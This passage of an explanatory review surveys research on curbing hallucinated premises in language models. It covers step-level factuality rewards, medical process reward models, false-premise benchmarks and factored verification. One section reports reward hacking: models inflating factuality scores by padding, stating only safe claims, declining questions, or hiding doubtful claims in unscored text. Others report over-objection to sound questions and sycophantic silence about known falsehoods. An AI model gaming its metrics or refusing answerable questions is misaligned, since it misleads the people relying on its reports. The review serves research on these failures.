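| 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 | 1990: +1 | 2015: −1 |

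Training now makes 1990 more likely wherever it appears, and 1992 less likely. As a side effect, it makes the right answer in chain 3 less likely, because that answer keeps the chain's advantage of −1.

FSPO checks sentences against the passages without testing the inferences between them. It penalises "2007" because the passages contradict it, although 2007 follows validly from 1992. If the passages didn't mention either year, all the sentences would score 0, and the false date would again be rewarded if the answer was right.

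#### The theoretical argument

Li and Ng give three mathematical reasons why rewarding only the answer might cause hallucinations. The first concerns noise. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and only right answers change it, by an amount g, then

average update = p × g

variance = p(1 − p) × g²

The variance p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, although they call it extremely high when p is small. As p shrinks, the standard deviation divided by the average update, √((1 − p)/p), grows, reaching about 10 when p is 0.01. On hard questions the model therefore usually learns nothing and occasionally makes a large update.

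Their second reason is that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and this variety produces more false statements. The third is that a model never earns a reward if it always gives the same wrong answer, so training never moves it away from that answer.

These arguments explain why training might be unstable or leave an error in place, but they are weaker at explaining why hallucinations increase. FSPO only partly solves the third problem. Its sentence scores help when the wrong chains differ from one another, but if the model writes the same wrong chain every time, all the rewards in the group are equal, every advantage is 0, and the scores have no effect.

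#### Results

Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, using the sentence scores only for the factual questions.

| Accuracy before → after | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 65.2% → 89.5% | 35.7% → 75.5% | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.2% → 89.4% | 51.6% → 74.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% |
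| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.5% → 86.2% | 33.1% → 68.3% | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% |

The first two columns are mathematics tests, and much of the gain there probably comes from practising on thousands of mathematics problems. On HaluEval-QA, the model has to choose between two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama's initial score of 36.7% is below that, which may be partly because some answers were in the wrong format, a problem that ordinary training could also fix.

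A fairer comparison is with GRPO trained on the same questions, with rewards only for the answers. In Li and Ng's plots for the Qwen base model, FSPO stays ahead of GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. The two methods produced responses of similar length, so FSPO did not improve its factuality score by writing less. Training on 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and did not further improve results on HaluEval-QA.

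Gui and colleagues object that methods like FSPO reward true statements that are irrelevant to the question. In their alternative, a step earns full credit only if the facts it uses belong to the smallest set needed for the answer. They also use the model's record before this training to set the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones. If the model got 50% of questions right and 40% wrong, a right answer earns 0.4, a wrong one loses 0.5, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 5/9, or about 56%.

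One method of rewarding true premises lowered the rate of hallucinated answers by 4.7 points and raised the rate of correct ones by 1.6 points, compared with earlier methods that reward verifiable answers. These are averages across three sets of questions that require combining facts. The facts each question requires must be specified in advance, which research datasets often do but ordinary users do not.

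A low step score can also trigger a correction. In ReARTeR (2025), a system that combines retrieval with step scores, the model revises a step that scores too low. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a similar idea to train small reasoning models. When a program detects an unfaithful sentence, it cuts the chain there and has the model continue from the text before it.

### Judging medical steps against the literature

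Medicine suits this approach because guidelines and textbooks cover many of the premises. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that reads retrieved medical documents along with the question and the chain. To make the training labels, they gave a large language model the documents, the question, the right answer and a chain, and had it mark each step as correct or incorrect. PRO-Step applies a similar approach to general questions.

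Yun and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter PRM to choose among 64 chains for each question, scoring each chain by its weakest step. These are average accuracies over seven medical tests:

| System | Best-of-N | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| MedS3, an earlier medical PRM | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Med-PRM | 72.6% | 73.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B, answering each question once, averaged 64.8%. Part of the difference comes from sampling 64 chains and from extra training of the model that writes them. MedS3 is a closer comparison because it also uses step scores, but its labels come from continuations. Med-PRM leads MedS3 by 2 to 3 points, but this compares whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the documents.

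The gains were largest on simulated clinical cases and smaller on MedMCQA, which mostly tests knowledge. One would expect the opposite if Med-PRM helped mainly by catching false medical facts. One reason may be that when Med-PRM answers a new question, its search query includes a randomly chosen chain, so a false premise in that chain can misdirect the search.

#### Which medical errors a PRM catches

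Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, built a test of medical PRMs from 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain and a version with errors inserted. The errors are of 14 types, and 86 physicians reviewed the material. Most models had trouble balancing missed errors against false alarms:

| Model | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% |
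| GPT-5.4, prompted to check the steps | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| PRM trained on similar examples | 75.7% | 95.2% |

Med-PRM catches the most errors but rejects three in five correct steps. It learned to judge steps with documents in front of it, so its score may depend on which documents it gets. The PRM in the last row, which Zheng and colleagues trained themselves, has the advantage of having practised on errors made in the same way as those in the test. Its results still show which types are hardest:

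| Inserted error | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Invented finding, such as a test result | 86.4% |
| Patient's circumstances ignored | 81.0% |
| Safety check removed | 68.8% |
| Medical fact replaced with a false one | 67.2% |
| Necessary earlier step removed | 53.4% |

An invented test result misreports a given premise, and a PRM can find it by comparing the chain with the question. A false medical fact resembles a false recalled premise, and the PRM missed a third of the false recalled premises. Adding training questions that contained replaced facts raised the detection rate for that type of error by about 10 points. These errors are artificial, so the rates may differ for the mistakes that models make naturally.

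Finding faulty steps did not lead to many more right answers. Zheng and colleagues used their process reward model (PRM) to choose among 64 chains, testing three models on two sets of medical questions. Weighted voting beat majority voting in all six cases, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and best-of-N did worse than majority voting in five of them.

#### Rewarding the use of evidence

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, reward a model for handling evidence well. The model can search medical sources as it reasons, and clinicians helped write criteria for five activities: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the final decision. A language model judges each step by the criteria that fit it. An opening step has to frame the question well, for example, while a step that follows a search has to appraise and apply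 what the search found. The advantage of step k in chain i is

Aᵢₖ = outcome advantage of chain i + 0.05 × process advantage of step k

The process advantage compares the step with others that the model wrote in similar situations. Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and measured average accuracy on seven medical tests:

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
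| No training, but able to search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Right answers | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Right answers and one process score per chain | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Right answers and process scores per step (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The average gain over rewarding answers alone is 5.8 points. The paper's introduction gives 10.8%, which these results do not support. A single process score for the whole chain adds almost nothing, probably because an early search then gets credit or blame for what happens later.

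More than half of the larger model's gain comes from one test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. The average gain on the other six tests is 2.5 points. FaithMed's advantage over outcome-only training also shrinks, to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger, if the models first learn from worked examples by DeepSeek-R1.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.9 out of 100 for acquiring evidence, up from 30.2, but only 41.4 for applying it and 19.1 for assessing the decision. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

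In some tasks, a program can apply the criteria without a language model. *Beyond Outcome Verification* does this for judging the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines set the decision rules. It reports F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than when only the outcome is rewarded.

### How a model can raise its score without better premises

A factuality reward measures something close to truth, and a model can often improve the measure more easily than its knowledge. Chen and colleagues studied this in long answers. If an answer makes T claims and a web search supports F of them, the basic reward is

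precision reward = F / (T + 1)

An answer with ten safe claims, all true, earns 10/11, or 0.91. An answer with 50 claims, of which 45 are true, earns 45/51, or 0.88, even though it contains far more correct information. A model that states only safe facts therefore gets the higher reward.

To counter this, they add a term for detail, log(1 + F), and a term for relevance, which is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. They tested several combinations on Llama 3.1 8B:

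| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second and third rewards made the answers more accurate and more detailed, but less useful. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term mostly solved this problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

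Shorter answers were a problem at an earlier stage, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

#### An independent test

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Chen and colleagues' reward and four other methods. The results on TruthfulQA and on a set of short biographies were:

| Training | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography claims supported | Supported claims per biography |
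|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

FAITH has the highest precision because the biographies it writes are no longer than a sentence. It learned from short answers to quiz-like questions, and its training rewarded any answer that appeared within the reference answer.

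Refusing to answer can also raise a score. KnowRL's correctness reward gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. On SimpleQA, the published KnowRL model declined most of the questions, and its reported score rose because the calculation leaves out refusals. FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the model also declined more often, and its total number of right answers did not increase.

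The test was not fair to every method, because Amatya and colleagues gave Chen and colleagues' method about a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added parameters. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies this method produced, which supports the worry about padding. But the rate was at least as high for the other methods that produced full-length biographies, so this short run does not show that the reward made padding more common.

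Their check of VeriScore, the scoring program that also underlies Chen and colleagues' reward, found a more basic problem. Where two people agreed about a claim, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A reward based on these verdicts penalises some well-supported claims, and a model can avoid the penalty by preferring facts that are easy to find online.

#### Padding and unscored text

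Padding can inflate FSPO's average too. A chain with one true and one false sentence averages 0, and adding three obvious truths, or repeating the true sentence three times, raises the average to 0.6. The sentence-level adjustment limits the benefit, because the words of the false sentence still get a negative advantage. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding directly by requiring each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary.

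A model can also move a doubtful claim to where it isn't scored. Chen and colleagues score only the final answer, so a false premise in the chain goes unpenalized if the answer leaves it out. The chains grew sharply longer early in training, leaving more room for such premises, but the published scores cover only the answers. FSPO scores the chain, but a model can leave a premise unwritten and state only the conclusion. How often models do either is an open question, and it matters to anyone who relies on the chain to learn why a model reached its answer.

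### Factuality rewards at larger scale

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model with 235 billion. Its developers had previously rewarded answers mainly for meeting a list of clinical criteria. Once the model met the common criteria, it began adding rarer details to gain the last few points, which increased the risk of false claims.

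They therefore added a fact-checker that tests each claim in an answer against medical sources. A single round of training can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning. This cut the number of searches by about 85%, but the system can mistakenly treat two claims as the same when they differ only in a drug's dose.

The factuality reward roughly halved the hallucination rate. General quality fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

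## Getting models to flag false or doubtful premises

A factuality reward can make false premises rarer, but some will remain, and a model can limit the harm by flagging doubtful premises to the user. Flagging the user's premises and flagging the model's own are separate tasks. If someone asks, "Since the Hubble telescope went into space in 1992, how old was it in 2025?", the model should dispute the date. If the question gives no date and the model supplies 1992 with low confidence, it should say that the date is its own assumption and may be wrong. Researchers have mostly studied how models handle users' premises. Making a model object more often is much easier than making it object to the right questions.

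### Telling a model to check the question

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CREPE, a collection taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". About a quarter of the questions in CREPE rest on a false premise. Wagner used 120 of these and 120 sound ones. The model answered each question twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

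With the ordinary prompt, the model explicitly contested none of the false premises. With the instruction, it contested 74% of them, but it also contested 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it wrongly objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

The 0% probably understates how readily the model objects. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer "in a few words" and allowed at most 24 tokens, half as many as the other prompt, and a reply counted as an objection only if it used certain explicit phrases. The 57% is harder to attribute to the test's design.

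False premises are also less common in ordinary use than in this test, where they made up half the questions. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions contain one. The model would contest 74 of those, along with 513 of the 900 sound questions:

justified share of objections = 74 / (74 + 513) ≈ 13%

About seven in eight objections would be mistaken.

A justified objection can still mislead if its correction is also false. Wagner used an entailment check to compare the objections with CREPE's corrections, and it confirmed only 53% of the explicit objections to false premises. Some of the others were confident but wrong, and some were probably right but worded differently. If only the confirmed objections count as correct, 39 of the 587 objections that the 1,000 questions would produce, or one in 15, would be both justified and correct.

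### Using internal activations to decide when to check

The instruction made the model object more without helping it tell which premises were false. Wagner therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, much as PULSE does to find doubtful steps. The probe takes the vector h at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes

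score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled questions. A low score suggests a false premise.

The table compares the probe with other signals on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen sound question gets a better score than a randomly chosen question with a false premise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

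| Signal | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| A program that sees only the words of the question | 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe works better than asking the model, but it is far from reliable. It scored much higher, 0.97 to 0.99, on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. However, the program that uses only the questions' words reached 0.87 there, because the two kinds of question come from different sources and use different vocabulary. CREPE is the fairer test because all its questions come from one forum.

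Wagner then used the probe to decide when to give the instruction. The model received it only with the 35% or so of questions that the probe scored as most doubtful, and answered the rest normally. For comparison, Wagner also gave the instruction with a random 35% of questions. The last column below applies the earlier calculation, assuming that one question in ten has a false premise.

| Model and policy | False premises contested | Sound questions contested | Justified share of objections |
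|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, always told to check | 74% | 57% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random 35% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe decides | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, always told to check | 76% | 78% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random 35% | 27% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probe decides | 41% | 16% | 22% |

Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of the objections. If precision means the share of objections that are justified, it only about doubles. The tradeoff is that the model misses more than half of the false premises. At least three in four of its objections are still mistaken.

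A stricter threshold leaves even more sound questions unanswered. Wagner looked for a threshold at which a model would answer at most 15% of the questions with false premises, and could certify one statistically for four of the five models. At that threshold, those four models answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the final test.

### What unnecessary objections cost

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found the same trade-off across four benchmarks and five model families. Methods that handled false premises better nearly always handled sound questions worse.

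To estimate how common false premises are, they labelled 100 real questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be from 8% to 21%. They expect the share to be higher in medicine and law, where people asking questions often lack background knowledge.

They then scored each method from 1 to 5 on both kinds of question and combined the scores:

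overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on sound questions

By this measure, answering the question directly was the best method, and asking the model to identify false premises first was the worst. To break even, a method has to gain about 6.7 points (0.87/0.13) on questions with false premises for every point it loses on sound questions. This weighting assumes that a missed false premise and a needless objection do equal harm. In medicine, accepting a patient's mistaken belief about which disease they have may do far more harm than an unnecessary correction, so a medical system could reasonably use different weights.

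Much of the problem lies in fact-checking. Many methods extract a question's presuppositions (the claims it takes for granted) and check each one. Wang and colleagues gave the checkers a correct list of presuppositions, so any remaining mistakes came from the checking itself. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Questions and evidence | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
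|---|---|---|
| Cancer, from memory | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer, with web search | 96% | 31% |
| Cancer, with web search and reasoning | 98% | 21% |
| Wikidata facts, from memory | 92% | 74% |
| Wikidata facts, with web search | 94% | 76% |
| Wikidata facts, with web search and reasoning | 94% | 76% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject claims they cannot verify, the same confusion of "unsupported" with "false" that causes problems in retrieval. The risk of a wrongful objection also grows with the number of presuppositions, because one wrong rejection is enough to trigger it. If a checker accepts 76% of true presuppositions and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a sound question with three presuppositions only 0.76³, or 44%, of the time.

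### When the evidence is in the prompt

False alarms were much rarer in a study where the model could check the request against supplied data. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models as shopping and reading assistants. Each model saw some of a user's history, a set of items and a request with one flaw. For example, one user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data do not include type sizes.

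On average, the models detected 51.5% of the flaws without being told to look for any. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, detected 60.0%, and GPT-5.5 detected 59.6%. The models usually dealt adequately with the flaws they detected, earning on average 84% of the available points for locating the problem and 79% for handling it.

Chen, Wu and Chang also compared 400 flawed requests with sound versions of the same requests. The models objected to 49.5% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. If one request in ten were flawed, about 91% of the objections would be justified, compared with 13% for Wagner's instructed Llama model. Several differences could explain the gap. Most of the models are much stronger, nobody told them to look for mistakes, and they could check the request against the data in front of them instead of relying on memory.

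Detection depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Flaw in the request | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Necessary information is missing | 10.0% |
| The request contradicts itself or the data | 62.9% |
| The data cannot confirm what the user wants | 76.8% |
| The request exceeds the system's powers or safety and legal limits | 67.2% |

Without the first group, average detection would be about 68%. The 10% partly reflects a strict view of what counts as a flaw. In one example, a user asks which of two weight benches can "support my weight and the plates I'm using". One bench has a listed limit of 600 pounds and the other has none. The benchmark treats the user's failure to state the weight as a flaw in the request, but a shop assistant might reasonably suggest the first bench and mention its limit.

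#### Programming problems

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on 1,800 programming problems made faulty by deleting information or inserting misleading comments and hints. The models detected between 12% and 57% of the faults unprompted, and between 46% and 81% when told to check for them. GPT-4.1 improved from 23% to 81%.

The study used three versions of each problem (correct, faulty, and faulty with the instruction) but never gave the instruction with a correct problem. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models objecting indiscriminately, as in Wagner's experiment. The result doesn't establish that models can find the faults and only need a reminder.

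Models can also waste effort on faulty problems. DeepSeek-R1, which detected the most faults unprompted, wrote answers 42% longer for faulty problems than for correct ones. Li and colleagues connect this with Fan and colleagues' earlier finding that missing premises lead reasoning models to write long, redundant chains.

#### Nonsense and mistaken methods

Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and some models rejected only 2%. The benchmark contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

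Developers also run their own tests, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included one on false premises in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the document, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The newest models in any of these tests date from the first half of 2026, so it is less clear how well the autumn models handle false premises.

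Some mistaken assumptions involve no false statement, so a fact-check cannot find them. *XYBench* (2026) tests models on questions in which the user has chosen the wrong method for their goal. Someone who wants a file's extension might ask how to get the last three characters of its name, which fails for "photo.jpeg" because the extension has four letters.

### Noticing a false premise without mentioning it

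Some models go along with falsehoods that they can correct when the framing is different. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a small model, Minerva-7B, answered questions about 25 facts, each framed in five ways. It made 18 errors when the question took a falsehood for granted, but one to four in each of the other framings.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found a similar effect in stronger models. They gave the models 300 false claims, first on their own and then inside routine task requests. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

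| Model | Corrected when the claim stood alone | Corrected inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The drop is less surprising given that the task requests also discouraged unsolicited commentary, so a model that left out the correction was partly following instructions. Chen, Lin and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of the request for each claim, so a single ordinary request may get a correction more often than the last column suggests.

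They looked inside Qwen3.5-9B to see whether it had missed the errors. The false words produced almost identical internal vectors in both settings, and the model found them about equally improbable. This suggests that the task changed what the model did about the error, not whether it registered one. They then tried to restore the corrections by adding a vector to the model's activations as it wrote:

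h′ = h + α × d

Here d is the average difference in activations between requests that led to a correction and matching requests that did not, and α sets the strength. The correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%. But the method adds the same vector whether or not the premise is false, so, like Wagner's instruction, it is useful only if it has little effect on responses to sound requests.

Reasoning models can also detect a flaw but not mention it in the answer. RPCBench includes seven models whose reasoning was available to the researchers. These models identified the flaw while reasoning in about 79% of responses, but in 27% of those cases the final answer did not mention it. When the flaw was missing information, the answer did not mention the gap 73% of the time. The models may often have decided that the gap did not matter.

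#### Whether reasoning helps

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests that assumed, with varying confidence, that the claims were true. Models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article with supporting evidence, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%.

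Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but it did not always improve judgement of both true and false claims. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B disputed 67.2% of false claims, up from 54.7%, but agreed with 69.8% of true ones, down from 76.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, by 1.6 points on false claims and 12.4 on true ones.

More reasoning is not always better, either. On RPCBench, detection was highest for moderately long chains, at 62.9%, and fell to 38.9% for the longest tenth of each model's chains. The drop may occur because harder requests lead to longer chains. When Chen, Wu and Chang adjusted for the type of flaw and other differences, detection levelled off as chains got longer instead of falling, but the overall quality of the responses still declined.

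### Training models to flag false premises

Rewarding a model for objecting to false premises would teach it to object to everything, unless the training also included questions with sound premises. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of question to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. The model first learned from worked examples, then trained with GRPO, which rewarded the right format, a correct answer and reasoning that another model judged coherent.

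The trained model classified 79.5% of the questions correctly, up from 75.9%. The paper also reports how often each verdict ("false premise" or "true premise") was right, and from those figures one can work out the detection and false-alarm rates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False premises detected | 64% | 70% |
| Sound questions rejected | 12% | 11% |
| Justified share of objections, with false premises in one question out of ten | 37% | 41% |

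The gain is modest, but false alarms fell slightly, so the model did not achieve it by objecting more often. The same automated process produced the training and test questions, so the gain could be smaller on questions from other sources.

Results from commercial models also suggest that training can make a large difference. On BullshitBench, Claude Opus 4.1 rejected 43% of the nonsense questions and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%. Arena attributes the improvement to specific training choices but does not know which ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any of the company's earlier models to leave flawed code unreported.

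Models also show signs of the opposite problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, meaning less likely to tell users what they want to hear. But it also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

### Marking the model's own assumptions

A model needs a different signal to flag a premise it may have misremembered than to challenge a question. On SelfAware, Wagner calculated five models' confidence from the probabilities of the words in their answers, and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.84. Confidence was much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. A model's confidence therefore contains some information about whether it has remembered a fact correctly, but little about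 whether the question makes sense. The evidence on right and wrong answers is thin, because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

Wagner's experiment scored whole answers of a few words. To flag premises in a chain, a model would have to attach a confidence to each one, such as "Hubble went into space in 1992 (60% sure)". These figures can be accurate on average without helping a reader find the false premises. Suppose a model recalls 100 facts and 29 are false, the estimated rate in REVEAL's older chains. If the model marks every fact "71% sure", its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but a reader can't tell which facts to look up.

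A better test is whether the flagged facts are false more often than the others. If the model flagged 42% of the false facts and 14% of the true ones, the rates that Wagner's probe achieved for questions, it would flag about 22 facts, and 12 of them would be false. More than half of its flags would then be correct, compared with 25% of the probe's flags for questions, but only because the facts in this example are false more often. As models improve and fewer of their facts are false, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms if the flagging rates for true and false facts stay the same.

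#### Doubts that models express in their chains

Models do express doubts as they reason. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim, and found that the models had expressed uncertainty in their reasoning in 57% of them. In most of these cases, the model then made small errors while gathering support for the claim, and those errors led to a confident conclusion. In the baseball chain in ReasonDiag, the model similarly came to treat something it had introduced with "I recall" as established fact.

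If the models had included these doubts in their answers, users would have been warned in more than half of the failures. Such warnings are less useful the more often the models express the same doubts about true claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues read only the failures, so their figures do not show how often that happens.

Listing assumptions raises a similar problem. VeriCoT, for example, writes out a chain's unstated premises, but listing a premise does not show that the model has low confidence in it. If a model has high confidence in the false premise that Hubble was launched in 1992, it may leave the date off a list of doubtful assumptions, or include it among twenty harmless ones, where a reader could miss it.

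A conditional answer is often the least disruptive way to flag a doubtful premise. By answering "If the launch was in 1992, the gallery opened in 2007", a model exposes the premise without refusing to answer or correcting the user. The reader loses a few seconds if the date is right, but knows what to look up if it is wrong. A program could also use the flag to start a search. RPCBench accepts conditional answers as one way of handling a flawed request.

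#### Guessing instead of declining

A model that marked its doubtful recollections would, at the extreme, decline to answer when it did not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

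Models differ widely on this measure, but a low rate does not guarantee that the answers a model gives are more reliable. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 50% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 6 |
| Questions declined | 10 | 54 |
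| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 11.1% | 13.0% |

The second model guesses far less readily and declines more than half of the questions, but when it does answer, it is slightly more likely to be wrong. Developers face this choice in practice. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

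If a chain uses ten recalled facts and only one is in doubt, an answer that identifies the doubtful one would also serve the user better than declining to answer. AA-Omniscience measures whether a model answers or declines, so a low hallucination rate does not show that the model can find the doubtful premise in a longer chain of reasoning.

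## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one separately

A model that judges a whole answer at once can easily miss one false premise among ten. Factored verification splits the answer into claims and has a model check each one in a separate prompt. A checker that doesn't see the original argument is less likely to copy its mistake, but it may still make the same mistake independently.

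### The original method

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, developed the method to find unsupported claims in summaries of academic papers:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims.
2. A model reads each claim with the source text and gives a probability that the source supports it.
3. A program multiplies the probabilities.
4. If the product is below a threshold, the program marks the summary as containing a hallucination.

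For a summary with n claims, the formula is

P(summary is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

They tested it on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs a faithful summary of each document with one that contains a subtle hallucination. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole summary, reasoning step by step | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Split and check all claims in one prompt | 63.3% | Not tested |
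| Split, then check each claim in its own prompt | 71.2% | 76.2% |

With ChatGPT, using separate prompts was 8 points more accurate than doing the same work in a single prompt. With GPT-4, the gain over judging the whole summary was only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

George and Stuhlmüller then had models revise summaries of eight paper abstracts using the criticisms of individual claims. The average number of hallucinations the method flagged fell from 1.26 to 0.69 per summary for GPT-4 and from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2. When GPT-4 tried to find and fix its errors without this procedure, the number rose from 1.55 to 2.13. The same method supplied the criticisms and counted the remaining errors, so the true improvement may be smaller. George and Stuhlmüller also read about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported"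 ones.

### Combining the probabilities

If an answer has ten premises and each has a 0.95 probability of being true, the product is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The answer therefore has about a 40% chance of containing a false premise, provided that the errors are independent. George and Stuhlmüller assumed independence for simplicity, but errors in one answer often have a common cause. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model has confused the Hubble telescope with another one, which would make all ten premises false. Otherwise, each premise has a 1% chance of being wrong for reasons of its own. Each premise is still about 95% likely to be true, but the probability that all ten are true is now

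0.96 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.87

If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the probability that all the claims are true could range from 0.50, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.95, if they always occur together. The upper limit is the probability of the claim least likely to be true. Using this minimum is the main alternative to multiplying the probabilities, as it is for PRM scores.

| Claims in the answer | Product | Weakest claim |
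|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 0.99 and one at 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Rating an answer by its weakest claim shows a reader what to look up, and it distinguishes an answer with one probable error from a long one with many small doubts. But this rating doesn't account for the number of claims, so it understates the risk in long answers.

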